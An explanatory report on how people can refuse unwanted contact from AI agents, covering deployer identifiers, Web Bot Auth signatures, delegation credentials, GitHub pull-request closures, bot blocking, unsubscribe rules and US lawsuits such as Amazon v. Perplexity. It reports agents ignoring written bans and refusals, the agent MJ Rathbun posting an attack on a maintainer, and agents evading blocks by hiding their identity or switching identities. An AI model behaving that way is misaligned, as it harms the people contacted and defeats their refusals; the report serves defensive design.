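Data protection law and telemarketing law both hold a company responsible for contact made in its name, but a person who refuses contact can use these laws only if they can find the company. Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, had only the agent's GitHub account name. An identifier that traces an agent to its deployer could supply the missing information. Large companies have begun to sign their agents' web requests with identifiers, but the best-known ones name only the provider, not the deployer, and an agent that carries one can still ignore refusals.

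### What should the identifier name?

Suppose the publisher's agent carries an identifier in every email and on every web visit, and the critic blocks whatever the identifier names.

| The identifier names | Her block stops working when the publisher | Who else she shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Switches to another model | Everyone using that model |
| The instance | Starts a new instance | Nobody |
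| An agent with continuing memory | Sets up a second agent, or wipes the first one's notes and renames it | Nobody, unless several deployers share the agent |
| The deployer | Obtains a new identity | The publisher's other agents |
| The provider | Switches to another provider | Everyone using that provider |

On Monday, instance 41 of the publisher's agent asks her for a review, and she blocks it. On Tuesday, the publisher starts instance 42 with the same instructions, and her block doesn't apply to it. She then blocks the provider. If 20,000 other deployers use that provider, she has blocked all of them too, including a festival whose agent wanted to invite her to speak. The publisher can switch to another provider that afternoon and write to her again.

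A block on the publisher avoids both problems. The deployer is also best able to act on a refusal, because it chooses the goal and can change every instance's instructions at once, as Adam Binksmith did in the AI Village. An instance can't make later instances honor the refusal, and a provider may not know the task exists. MJ Rathbun's deployer switched between several providers' models, so a provider's label would have kept changing, while a deployer's would have stayed the same.

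An identifier that names only the deployer can be too broad for a large organisation. If a physicist's agent pesters the critic, she may not want to block the student newspaper's agent at the same university. The university could give each department its own identifier beneath a shared one, and she could then block one department or the whole university. A refusal should cover the whole organisation by default, because otherwise a company could escape refusals by creating new departments.

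After a breach, instance identifiers can still help an investigator work out whether the instance that wrote on Tuesday had access to Monday's refusal or the publisher had failed to pass it on.

### From instances to the people behind them

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for instances. It compares them to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular Boeing 747 and leads to its maintenance history. Each ID combines a unique string with attributes, which are any information that might help someone deal with the instance, such as past incidents or the name of the company running it. The paper defines an instance narrowly, as roughly one chat session, and even asking a chatbot to regenerate an answer creates a new instance.

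A block on the string alone would end with the session, but the attributes could extend it. One attribute can link an instance to the instance that created it. If the publisher's agent starts 50 helpers, one for each critic, every helper's ID could lead back to the original agent, and a refusal given to one helper could cover them all. If an employee opens a new session the next day, that link is missing, and only an attribute about the user, the person giving the instructions, would connect the two sessions.

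Chan and colleagues suggest that that attribute may be appropriate only when the stakes are high, and that perhaps only government authorities should be able to read it. But they count contacting real humans among the activities for which IDs seem most warranted. They also want services to stay open to instances without IDs. This makes sense for an experiment, but it would leave a refuser exposed to agents from anyone who didn't take part.

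Chan, Wei and colleagues put more weight on the people behind agents in a later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). They describe identity binding, which means confirming a person's or company's identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to car number plates. A cyclist can note a plate without learning the driver's name, and the authorities can look the driver up.

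Binding an agent to a person therefore doesn't require publishing that person's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for legal action, or confirm only that a real person is responsible. If MJ Rathbun had carried such an identifier, Shambaugh could have blocked it and sent a complaint through the intermediary, instead of waiting for the deployer to come forward.

### Credentials that name both the agent and its user

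Many agents log in to websites as their users, so the sites can't tell whether the user or the agent is acting. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, calls this impersonation. It recommends delegation instead, in which the agent presents an access token, a kind of digital pass, that names both the user who gave the authority and the agent using it.

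The two names would let a forum turn away the publisher's agent and still admit the publisher's publicist when she logs in herself. If the agent impersonated her, the forum would have to admit both or ban both.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) lists what an outsider should be able to verify: that the visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has given it the permissions it needs. For the publisher, this could work as follows:

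1. The publicist logs in to an identity service, which confirms who she is.
2. She approves a credential that names her and the agent and sets limits, such as "read public pages and send review requests until 30 June".
3. The agent shows the credential to each service it uses.
4. The service checks that the credential is genuine, is still in date and covers the action.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) makes the second step stricter. Its software checks the owner's identity biometrically on her own device before it signs the credential with her private key.

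The critic has no part in any of these steps. The credential proves that the publicist allowed the agent to send review requests, but doesn't show whether anyone wants to receive them. This is because the technology comes from company computer systems, where the organisation that grants permission usually owns whatever the agent will use, whereas the publicist doesn't own the critic's inbox.

Credentials that limit what an agent can delegate would still help. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a kind that an agent can pass on to a helper with narrower permissions but never wider ones. If the publisher's email service wrote "not this critic" into the first credential, every helper down the chain would inherit the exclusion without relying on any model's memory, and none could remove it. The exclusion wouldn't cover a new chain of agents unless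 the publisher also kept the refusal on its suppression list.

### How Web Bot Auth works

The identity scheme closest to general use is Web Bot Auth, which lets automated visitors sign their requests for web pages. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current design. Suppose the publisher signs its agent's visits to the critic's website:

1. The publisher's software creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign. Anyone may have the public key, which can only check signatures.
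2. The publisher puts the public key in a directory, a small file at a standard place on its own web domain.
3. When the agent requests a page, the software signs a short text containing the critic's domain, the directory's address, and the times at which the signature begins and expires. It sends the signature with the request.
4. The critic's website, or a network that handles its traffic, fetches the public key from the directory. It can keep a copy for later visits.
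5. It checks the signature with that key. If the two fit, it can allow, slow down or block the visitor according to the directory's address.

This example uses RSA, one of several possible methods, to show why only the publisher can sign. Its numbers are far too small to be secure. A public formula turns the text into the number 4. The private key is 7, the public key is 3, and every result is the remainder after dividing by 33. The publisher computes 4^7 = 16,384, which leaves 16, and sends 16 as the signature. The website computes 16^3 = 4,096, which leaves 4. This matches the text's number, so the signature is valid. With keys hundreds of digits long, nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

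The directory's address identifies the publisher, so the critic's block still applies after the publisher replaces its keys. A website can also respond to an unsigned request by asking for a signature.

A valid signature proves only that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request. It doesn't show who runs the agent or whether its intentions are good. The draft requires the signature to cover the website's name or the page's address, but not the content the agent submits. If the publisher's agent filled in the critic's contact form, she could prove that the publisher's software had signed a request to her site. To prove which message came with it, she would also need a digest of the content, which is optional.

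Anyone who intercepts the signature may also be able to reuse it on the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. In August 2025, Willison captured a request from ChatGPT's agent with a signature that was valid for one hour and also covered the specific page requested. Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, told an IETF mailing list that he and a colleague doubted whether such signatures were secure enough for this use. He proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it.

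### Who signs now, and in whose name?

Web Bot Auth isn't yet a standard. The IETF working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, according to IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), and it can still change. Three large companies have started using the method anyway:

- OpenAI signs the requests of ChatGPT Work's cloud browser as chatgpt.com. Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which protect or host websites, verify these signatures automatically, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*.
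- Google signs some of the requests that its Google-Agent makes, as agent.bot.goog. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* tells website owners to keep using older checks as well.
- Amazon offered signing in a preview version of its AgentCore Browser, a browser for developers' agents. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) presents it as a way for agents to face fewer tests meant to keep bots out.

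As Amazon's sales pitch shows, companies sign because they want websites to let their agents in. A label that mainly helped people refuse those agents would be much less attractive to them.

OpenAI's signature is the same for everyone who uses its cloud browser. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists OpenAI as the operator but classes access as "intermediary", which means end users can control the agent. The critic can therefore block all these users or none. If one of them sends agents to her contact form every day, she can't use the signature to single him out.

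*Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* (Singh, 2026) proposes a way to identify deployers instead. Most small deployers can't easily run their own key directory, so a registry would publish their public keys for them, with a separate address for each deployer. Deployers would keep their private keys, and their identity would survive a change of hosting company or model provider. A refusal to deal with someone like MJ Rathbun's deployer would need that continuity to last. The separate addresses would also keep one deployer's abuse from getting the others blocked. The proposal is an individual draft that the working group hasn't adopted, and Singh has an interest in the idea because he has built software for such directories.

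### What standards bodies and payment networks are doing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a planned demonstration of how companies could identify their own agents, limit what they may do and log their actions. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, so the first project won't cover an outside agent that sends a critic an unsolicited message.

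The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and the demonstration was still being planned in November, according to the listing for Galluzzo's talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The work could still help refusers indirectly, because a company that can trace each action to a particular agent and employee can find out who ignored a refusal. It would then be harder for the company to claim that it had no way to find out.

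The OpenID Foundation published its white paper in October 2025. In its response to NIST the following March, it warned that users and agents expect detailed results from identity and access systems that are still maturing, and that this mismatch creates security risks (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

Payment companies have moved faster, because a merchant won't ship goods unless it knows somebody has authorised the payment. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes three of the resulting systems. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs a mandate that is valid only for the contents of one transaction, and the system returns a receipt. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol standardises how agents check out, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants verify an agent. Mastercard's Agent Pay is a similar scheme.

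Refusals could use the same kind of receipt. Before the publisher's agent wrote to anyone, its email service could sign a record showing when it had checked for a refusal and for which message. But payments have safeguards that are harder to copy, because a bank has identified the card's account holder and the merchant can refuse to sell without the bank's approval. No bank has identified the sender of an unsolicited email, and the recipient doesn't get to approve it before it arrives.

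### What a refusal needs besides an identifier

Identifying an agent doesn't oblige it to do anything. OpenAI signs its cloud browser's requests, but warns in its documentation that robots.txt rules may not apply to its fetcher, ChatGPT-User. A website that recognises a signed visitor can block it, but this protects only that website. Meunier and Major's draft gives sites no way to share information about an agent, and it covers web requests, not email. If the critic blocks the publisher on her website, its agent can still email her at the newspaper.

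An identifier would need three additions to make a refusal last. One is a way to send the refusal to the deployer. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a public card describing each signing agent, and that card could include an address for refusals. The critic, or software acting for her, would send a short notice there: "No contact from any agent of this publisher, at any of these addresses." Because the notice would go to the publisher itself, the publisher couldn't blame an instance for forgetting her reply.

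Deployers must also be required to check these notices before each contact, either by law or by contract as a condition of being listed in a directory. A contractual requirement would be quicker to introduce, but it would bind only deployers who wanted to be listed.

Finally, someone other than the deployer must be able to withdraw the identifier after repeated breaches. When a deployer runs its own Web Bot Auth directory, only the deployer can remove its keys. In Singh's design, the registry can remove them. Even then, websites will accept a removed key until their stored copy of the directory expires. The example in Meunier and Major's draft lets them keep a copy for a day, while Singh's software sets the limit at five minutes. At one request per second, an agent could make 86,400 more requests in a day, or 300 in five minutes.

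The refuser also has to be able to withdraw her refusal. If the critic later agrees to review for the publisher, she should not have to persuade a registry that the publisher has reformed.

### Cheap new identities

A deployer whose identifier has a bad record can get a new one. Meunier and Major acknowledge that nothing stops an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another, and that their protocol is meant for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

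A new identity gets the publisher's agent completely around the critic's block if she refused only that publisher, but not if she refused all agents, because the visitor still identifies itself as an agent. To get past a general refusal, it would have to stop signing and pass as a person. Easily obtained identities are therefore mainly a problem for people who want to deal with some agents and not others, as many maintainers and businesses do.

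A bond would make new identities expensive for deployers who abuse them. Suppose a sender earns five cents per email, and email services cut off each identity after 1,000 messages. Each identity brings in $50, so if a new domain costs $10, the sender makes $40. If the directory also requires a $200 bond, which the sender forfeits for ignoring refusals, the sender loses $160 on each identity. An honest deployer gets the bond back and gives up only the interest, which at 5% is $10 a year.

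Somebody would have to decide when a deployer forfeits its deposit, and a rival could file false complaints. The receipts described above would help an honest deployer defend itself. A flat deposit would be trivial for a large company but an obstacle for a student, so it should rise with the number of strangers an agent contacts. Someone whose agent writes to five people a week might not need a deposit.

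Verification is the other way to make identities scarce. Singh suggests that directories publish how thoroughly they have checked each deployer. The lightest check confirms only that the deployer holds a key, the next that it controls a domain, and the strictest verifies its legal identity. The critic's email service could then accept first contact only from agents whose deployers had passed the strictest check. A determined company could still register subsidiaries, but that takes more time and leaves more evidence than buying a domain.

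### Privacy, stolen keys and gatekeepers

The strictest check would reduce the privacy of people who use consumer assistants, because they are the deployers. If a person's agent had to name her on every website, a clinic or a political group could tell that she had looked at its pages, even if she never contacted it. Meunier and Major advise against keys that identify a particular human. They also advise against long-lived, globally unique key identifiers, because these make tracking easier. But a refusal can last only if something about the deployer stays the same.

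Pseudonymous credentials could reconcile the two. An issuer verifies the person once and gives her a credential. Her software uses it to produce a different, fixed pseudonym for each website. The critic's site can block her pseudonym permanently without knowing her name, and she can't get a second one there. The clinic sees an unrelated pseudonym, so the two sites can't match their records of her. If she commits a serious breach and the design allows it, a court could order the issuer to help identify her.

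This works for one website but less well for a refuser with several addresses. The critic's newspaper inbox and her podcast site would receive different pseudonyms, and neither could recognise a sender the other had blocked. She would have to register both as belonging to one refuser so that the credential produced the same pseudonym for each. Simpler pseudonyms are easy to replace. Pauly (2026) announced that an IETF group was considering a format that includes pseudonymous keys sent with the request, but a blocked deployer can generate another key unless an issuer limits each person to one.

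A less demanding scheme would require identification only for some actions. An agent could read a public page anonymously but would need an identifier to send a message or submit code. Most of the harm in the AI Village and matplotlib cases came from contact, and anonymous reading protects people who have good reason to keep their interests private.

If a thief signs requests with the festival's stolen key, the festival could look responsible and the critic may block it. The festival can replace the key and keep its address, but the thief can keep using the old one until websites refresh their copies. It is safer for the agent never to hold the key. The access control survey describes systems in which a separate custodian keeps the credentials and carries out only approved operations, so a prompt injection can't trick the agent into giving them away. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines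 on protecting identity and access tokens from theft and misuse.

Large networks could also become gatekeepers. One of the draft's two editors works at Cloudflare, which verifies signatures for the websites it protects, and the other works at Google, which runs agents that need access to those websites. Singh writes that lists of approved agents, which networks and websites draw up by hand, can accommodate tens of well-known services but not hundreds of thousands of small deployers. A student's agent could therefore get less access than a large company's, even if the student's agent behaves well and the company's does not.

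The design is open, since any website can fetch a public key and check a signature without asking Cloudflare. Hosted directories would let small deployers take part, if several directories compete and deployers can appeal against removal. The critic has an interest in this too, because if one network decides which agents are trustworthy, it may let through agents that she has refused.

### Agents that use a person's own browser or email account

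All of these schemes have trouble with an agent that doesn't identify itself. Suppose the publicist lets an agent control the browser on her laptop, where she is already logged in to Gmail, and it writes to 500 critics from her account. The requests come from her usual browser and internet connection and carry no agent signature. The emails pass every authentication check because they come from Gmail. To both Google and the critics, the publicist appears to have sent them herself.

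A website can't identify an agent by its missing signature. Meunier and Major point out that an unsigned request doesn't show whether its sender is human, automated or trying to hide, and nearly all requests from people are unsigned. A website that refused unsigned visitors would shut out its human readers. Requiring everyone to prove they are human would avoid that, but would burden millions of people to stop a much smaller number of agents.

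Some of the gap could close if agent software identified itself as an agent. A company that sells a browser agent could have the agent sign its requests, even when it runs on a customer's laptop, and an email service could label messages that an agent sends using a delegation token. Lawmakers could require both from commercial products. Hobbyists who build their own agents, or change the code of someone else's, could still leave the label out.

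In those cases, the account's behaviour is better evidence for the email service than its credentials. The publicist might email 20 strangers on a busy day. If her account emails 500 in an afternoon, Google can slow it down without determining whether she or an agent is sending the messages.

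## What can be done about agents that ignore a refusal?

If an agent reads a refusal and carries on, somebody else has to stop it. Code-hosting sites, website networks and email services can block an agent without knowing who sent it. Courts can order a deployer to stop or to pay, but only if the refuser can find the deployer and afford to sue.

### Closing a project to outsiders

*From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (Shigeoka, 2026) describes two settings that GitHub added on 13 February 2026. One turns off a project's pull requests. The other lets only collaborators, who already have permission to change the project's code, open them. GitHub also has an older limit that can block newly created accounts, or everyone who has never contributed before, for up to six months.

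These settings stop agents that would ignore a written ban, because GitHub rejects their pull requests. Nearly all the agents tested on RepoComplianceBench ignored such a ban. A deployer can't get around the settings by starting a new session or instance. An agent can also find the restriction before it writes any code, because GitHub includes it in the data it gives to software. For example, the entry for the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is "collaborators_only". OpenAI stopped accepting uninvited pull requests to that project in January because reviewing them had become a bottleneck.

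Other projects have closed in different ways:

- tldraw, a drawing tool, automatically closes every pull request from outside. Its founder, Steve Ruiz, had been using an agent to write up minor problems as issues. Outsiders then fed those issues to their own agents, which sent back code that passed the automatic tests but ignored the project's design.
- Ladybird, a web browser with more than 1,200 contributors, announced on 5 June that only its maintainers would change the code from then on. It closed all the pull requests that were already open and ruled out sending code through issues, comments or email instead.
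- Flue, a framework for building agents, turns each outside pull request into an issue or a discussion, according to the newsletter Latent Space.
- Ghostty, a terminal program, accepts pull requests only from people whom a trusted member has vouched for. Its tool, Vouch, keeps the names in a text file inside the project and checks each new pull request against it.

Ladybird's founder, Andreas Kling, said that a substantial patch used to take a lot of work, so maintainers could treat it as a sign of good faith. An agent can now produce one in minutes. Kling also worried about attackers who earn a project's trust to slip in a vulnerability, so agents were only part of the reason.

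None of these controls distinguishes an agent from a person. They exclude strangers but let insiders use as much AI as they like. In January 2026 Matteo Collina, a member of the committee that runs Node.js, submitted about 19,000 lines of code written with a lot of help from Claude. A collaborators-only rule would have allowed that submission but blocked a student who had written ten lines by hand.

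The harm to newcomers is hard to measure, because someone who gives up leaves no record. Matplotlib, which sets tasks aside for beginners, would probably lose a lot by turning them away, because it would have fewer people to take over later. Flue's creator, Fred Schott, admits that if a project keeps narrowing, nobody is left to run it when the maintainers go on holiday.

Most of the closed projects still take bug reports and suggestions, so newcomers can contribute that way. Some outsiders now send Codex a written proposal with a link to sample code in their own copy of the project. Vouching is more open than closure, since a beginner can earn a place by talking to people first, but it favours the confident and the well connected. Vouch's list is plain text, so other projects could copy it, and a trusted newcomer wouldn't have to start again at each one.

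Closing pull requests wouldn't have stopped MJ Rathbun from arguing in the comments under an issue or from posting its attack on Shambaugh to its blog, where GitHub's settings had no effect.

### The case for guiding agents

Some maintainers would rather use agents than refuse them. Nicholas Tindle, an engineer at AutoGPT, an open-source project for building agents, had around 150 open pull requests when GitHub interviewed him in May, many of them written by agents. In GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, he describes a contributor's agent as "basically somebody else paying for your compute".

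AutoGPT first improved its contributor guidelines, which changed nothing because agents didn't read them. It then put short instructions in the folders where agents were working. It also warned that it would automatically close any pull request that didn't follow its template, and agents began to follow the template before AutoGPT switched the automation on. The template also asks for a test plan, worded to prompt the agent to run the program and try the change. Tindle says that almost all the pull requests he gets now work, although many don't fit the project's plans.

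This is one maintainer's account, and GitHub, which sells its own coding agent, has an interest in projects staying open to agents. But the results fit those of Yang and colleagues, whose agents readily did extra work when told to and hardly ever withdrew. Guidance can therefore improve what agents send, but it does much less for a project that wants them to send nothing.

One of AutoGPT's checks could help such a project. Contributors must sign a licence agreement on a separate site, which requires logging in to GitHub in a browser, and AutoGPT closes the pull request if nobody has signed after a week. Agents are bad at this for now, partly because few deployers want to give an agent a browser logged in to their GitHub account. The signature brings a human back into the process and takes a genuine newcomer a couple of minutes. But a deployer who gives an agent full use of a computer could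 get past the check, and agents are getting better at using browsers.

### Blocking agents from a website

Website owners can leave blocking to a content network, a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai that receives visitors' requests and passes them on to the site. The network can refuse to pass on an agent's request, which is much firmer than robots.txt because an agent can ignore robots.txt but can't get the page if its request is blocked. The network can also use what it learns about a visitor on one site to protect its other customers.

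Cloudflare's default for new domains covers only pages with advertising. The critic's contact page probably has none, so she would have to add a rule for that page herself.

The network also has to recognise the agent. This is easy if the agent gives its name or signs its requests with Web Bot Auth. An agent that poses as an ordinary browser is harder to spot. If it runs in a data centre, its internet address is a clue, because few people browse from data centres, but its operator can hide the address by sending the requests through other people's home connections. An agent inside a person's own browser is still the hardest to recognise.

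Even Amazon, with all its money and expertise, has had mixed results in blocking agents. It tried to block the shopping agent in Perplexity's browser and failed, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). It did better in September 2026 against Muse, Meta's personal agent. People who sent Muse to the store began to see a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's terms, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself, so Amazon must have recognised it in some other way. The company hasn't disclosed how many of Muse's visits it missed or how many human customers saw the message by mistake.

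A detector's false alarms matter because most sites have far more human visitors than agents. Suppose a site gets 100,000 visits a day from people and 1,000 from agents, and its detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. It then challenges more people (1,000) than agents (900). The usual challenge is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. CAPTCHAs are a nuisance for everyone and a serious barrier for many blind people, and AI models can now solve a lot of them.

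A site can greatly reduce this burden by checking visitors only when they try to make contact. If 200 of the 100,000 people use the contact form each day, the same detector wrongly challenges two of them. Agents could still read the site, but the critic's main objection is to the messages.

### Why unsubscribe rules miss an agent's emails

Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have imposed extra rules on bulk senders. For Google, that means anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. A bulk sender's marketing messages must offer a one-click unsubscribe, which works like this:

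1. The sender adds a hidden line to each message, containing a web address that is unique to the recipient.
2. Gmail reads the line and shows an "Unsubscribe" button next to the sender's name.
3. When the recipient clicks the button, Gmail sends a request to that web address. She doesn't have to log in or visit the sender's site.
4. The sender has two days to take her off the list.

Google can reject a bulk sender's messages, or put them in the spam folder, if the sender breaks these rules or too many recipients report its messages as spam. It tells senders to keep spam reports below 0.3% of messages.

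The unsubscribe button would suit refusals to agents well. Ordinary software receives the refusal and updates the list, so no model has to interpret an angry reply. But the senders Robin Sloan describes don't have to provide one. A personal Gmail account can send about 500 messages a day, a tenth of the bulk threshold, so one person's agent could write to 500 writers a day. If 200 people did this, they would send 100,000 messages a day, none of which would need an unsubscribe button.

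Spam filters also find an agent's messages harder to recognise than thousands of copies of the same advertisement, because the agent words each message differently and mentions the recipient's own work. If the critic blocks the address, Gmail puts later messages from it in her spam folder without telling the sender. The sender never learns of the refusal, and another account can write to her the next day.

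Email services could close much of this gap by counting how many new people an account writes to instead of how many messages it sends. For example, they could require an unsubscribe button in emails from any account that writes to more than 50 new people in a day. This would affect some people who aren't using agents, such as someone inviting guests to a conference, but they would have to do little more than add a button.

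### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The best-known lawsuit over agents concerns Amazon's refusal to allow them in its store when some customers wanted to use them. Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can search for products on Amazon and buy them from the user's own account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them.

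In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of “subterfuge” and said it had repeatedly asked the company to identify Comet. Amazon sued a few days later, arguing that trespass is just as unlawful when it “involves code rather than a lockpick”, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Perplexity called Amazon's threat bullying and an attack on users' freedom to choose their assistant.

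Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the primary US law against hacking. It had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), favoured Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could shut out another company even if users had willingly given that company their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had yet applied this rule to AI agents.

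On 9 March 2026, the trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon until the case was decided, holding that Amazon's refusal counted even though the users had given permission. The order never took effect. The appeals court put it on hold about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and cancelled it on 4 August.

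The appeal turned on how the assistant works:

1. The user asks it to find a product.
2. It takes a screenshot of the user's browser and sends it to Perplexity's computers.
3. Perplexity's computers send back an instruction, such as which button to press.
4. The user's browser carries out the instruction and sends the request to Amazon.

Perplexity's computers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. The assistant can't be the one accessing it, because the Act applies only to persons and the assistant is “a tool, not a person for statutory purposes”. The judges also worried that a ruling for Amazon could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), they also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak.

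The judges found that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon at all, so they didn't decide whether a user's permission outweighs a site's refusal. They wrote that they were not creating “a new legal regime governing agentic AI”, and they left open how the Act would apply to an agent with more autonomy or one whose maker's computers contact the site directly. A court might treat OpenAI's cloud browser differently, because it runs on computers the user doesn't own.

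The decision is also preliminary, finding only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims with the evidence so far. On 10 September the appeals court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in which it relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

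The decision has a drawback for refusers, because the legally safest design for an agent is also the hardest for a website to detect. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that operate agents to avoid direct connections between their own computers and other people's websites, which means having the agent work through the user's own browser.

It also shifts responsibility from the company that makes the agent to the person who uses it. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users instead. Few retailers would want to sue their own customers. By the same reasoning, the person who accessed GitHub in the matplotlib case was MJ Rathbun's deployer, whom Shambaugh couldn't identify.

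### Contract, trespass and public websites

An agent that opens the critic's public contact form to pester her is unlikely to have broken the CFAA, because her website is open to everyone. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to access information don't break the Act by accessing it for an improper purpose. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit decided in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* that collecting data from public web pages probably isn't access without authorisation.

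A contract claim can succeed where a CFAA claim fails. The judges in Amazon's case noted in a footnote that their decision didn't affect Amazon's terms of service. LinkedIn lost its appeal under the CFAA, but the trial court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting data and using fake profiles. Under a court-approved settlement that ended the case, hiQ owed $500,000 and had to stop these practices permanently.

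But a contract binds only those who have agreed to it. Amazon's customers accept its terms when they open an account, while most visitors to the critic's site haven't agreed to any terms. She could add a checkbox to her contact form saying, "I am not an AI agent, and I accept the terms of this site." An agent that ticked it might bind its deployer to those terms, or at least give the critic proof of a false statement. She would still have to find the deployer and show a loss, and the loss from one unwanted message is close to zero.

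Trespass law protects computers as well as land, but the owner generally has to show some harm to the machine. In 2000 a judge temporarily barred Bidder's Edge, a price-comparison site, from searching eBay, which it had been doing about 100,000 times a day. The companies later settled, so the case ended without a final decision.

*Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) is a final decision of California's Supreme Court and much closer to the critic's problem. A former employee sent six rounds of critical emails to as many as 35,000 Intel workers, and continued after Intel told him to stop. The court ruled that this wasn't trespass because the emails hadn't damaged Intel's computers or slowed them down. Unwanted emails to a single critic won't meet that standard either. Hamidi did remove people from his list when they asked, which some agents don't do.

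### What courts make of robots.txt

Ziff Davis, which publishes the technology sites CNET and Mashable, tried to establish in a case against OpenAI that ignoring robots.txt is itself illegal. US copyright law forbids anyone to get around a technical measure that “effectively controls access” to a protected work. Ziff Davis argued that its robots.txt file was such a measure and that OpenAI's crawler had got around it.

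On 15 December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed this claim. He compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to the lawn because anyone can walk past it. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reproduces the passage.

Ziff Davis asked to add more detail, including an allegation that OpenAI had reconfigured its crawler to bypass robots.txt after employees found that obeying it hindered their work. Three days later, Stein (2025) refused the request in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. He wrote that even if all of this was true, robots.txt stops a crawler only if the crawler's maker chooses to obey it. The ruling ends only that claim in the trial court, and Ziff Davis may be able to appeal once the rest of the case is over.

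Technical barriers have done better. Reddit is suing SerpApi, which sells a tool for collecting Google's search results, and Perplexity, which allegedly used it to get Reddit posts. Google guards its results with CAPTCHAs and other tests, and Reddit says SerpApi got past them with disguised connections and false browser names. The judge allowed most of Reddit's copyright claims to proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), and accepted that a barrier can control access even if it lets people through, much as a door with facial recognition might open only for residents.

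That decision is preliminary too, because the court hasn't yet tested whether Reddit's allegations are true. In a separate case, another court dismissed Google's own claims against SerpApi because Google hadn't given enough detail about its licences. Still, the two rulings on robots.txt and CAPTCHAs suggest that a refusal carries more weight in a US court if the owner backs it with a technical barrier, even one that a determined agent can get past.

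The law protects copyrighted works, so it might apply to an agent that got past a CAPTCHA to read the critic's reviews, but probably not to one that did so only to send her a message. Goldman adds that neither of Stein's rulings settles whether robots.txt matters in trespass or computer-access cases. He searched a large legal database for decisions mentioning the file or similar signals and found only 17.

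### Is the deployer liable for what the agent sends?

Existing law can already hold a deployer responsible for advertising. In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act covers commercial email, including a single message. The sender must provide a way to opt out and honour any opt-out within ten business days. A breach can cost more than $50,000 per email, and the business whose product the email promotes can be liable along with whoever sent it. An opt-out, like a do-not-call request, applies whichever of the deployer's instances writes the next email.

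The Act gives some legal weight to a notice on a website. An unlawful email becomes a more serious offence if the sender took the address automatically from a site that had posted a notice that it wouldn't pass on addresses for mailing. In some lawsuits, the court can then triple the damages. The critic could post such a notice today, but it would help only if the email was already unlawful for another reason.

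She can't sue under the Act herself, though. Only regulators, state attorneys general and internet providers can, and none of them is likely to act over two emails. The Act also doesn't cover non-commercial messages, such as the AI Village's thank-you messages. Telemarketing law does let individuals sue, but it covers calls and texts, not email.

Under a California law known as AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't defend a lawsuit over harm it caused by saying that the AI acted autonomously. The law doesn't make unwanted contact illegal, so the refuser still needs some other ground for suing. The deployer can also still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

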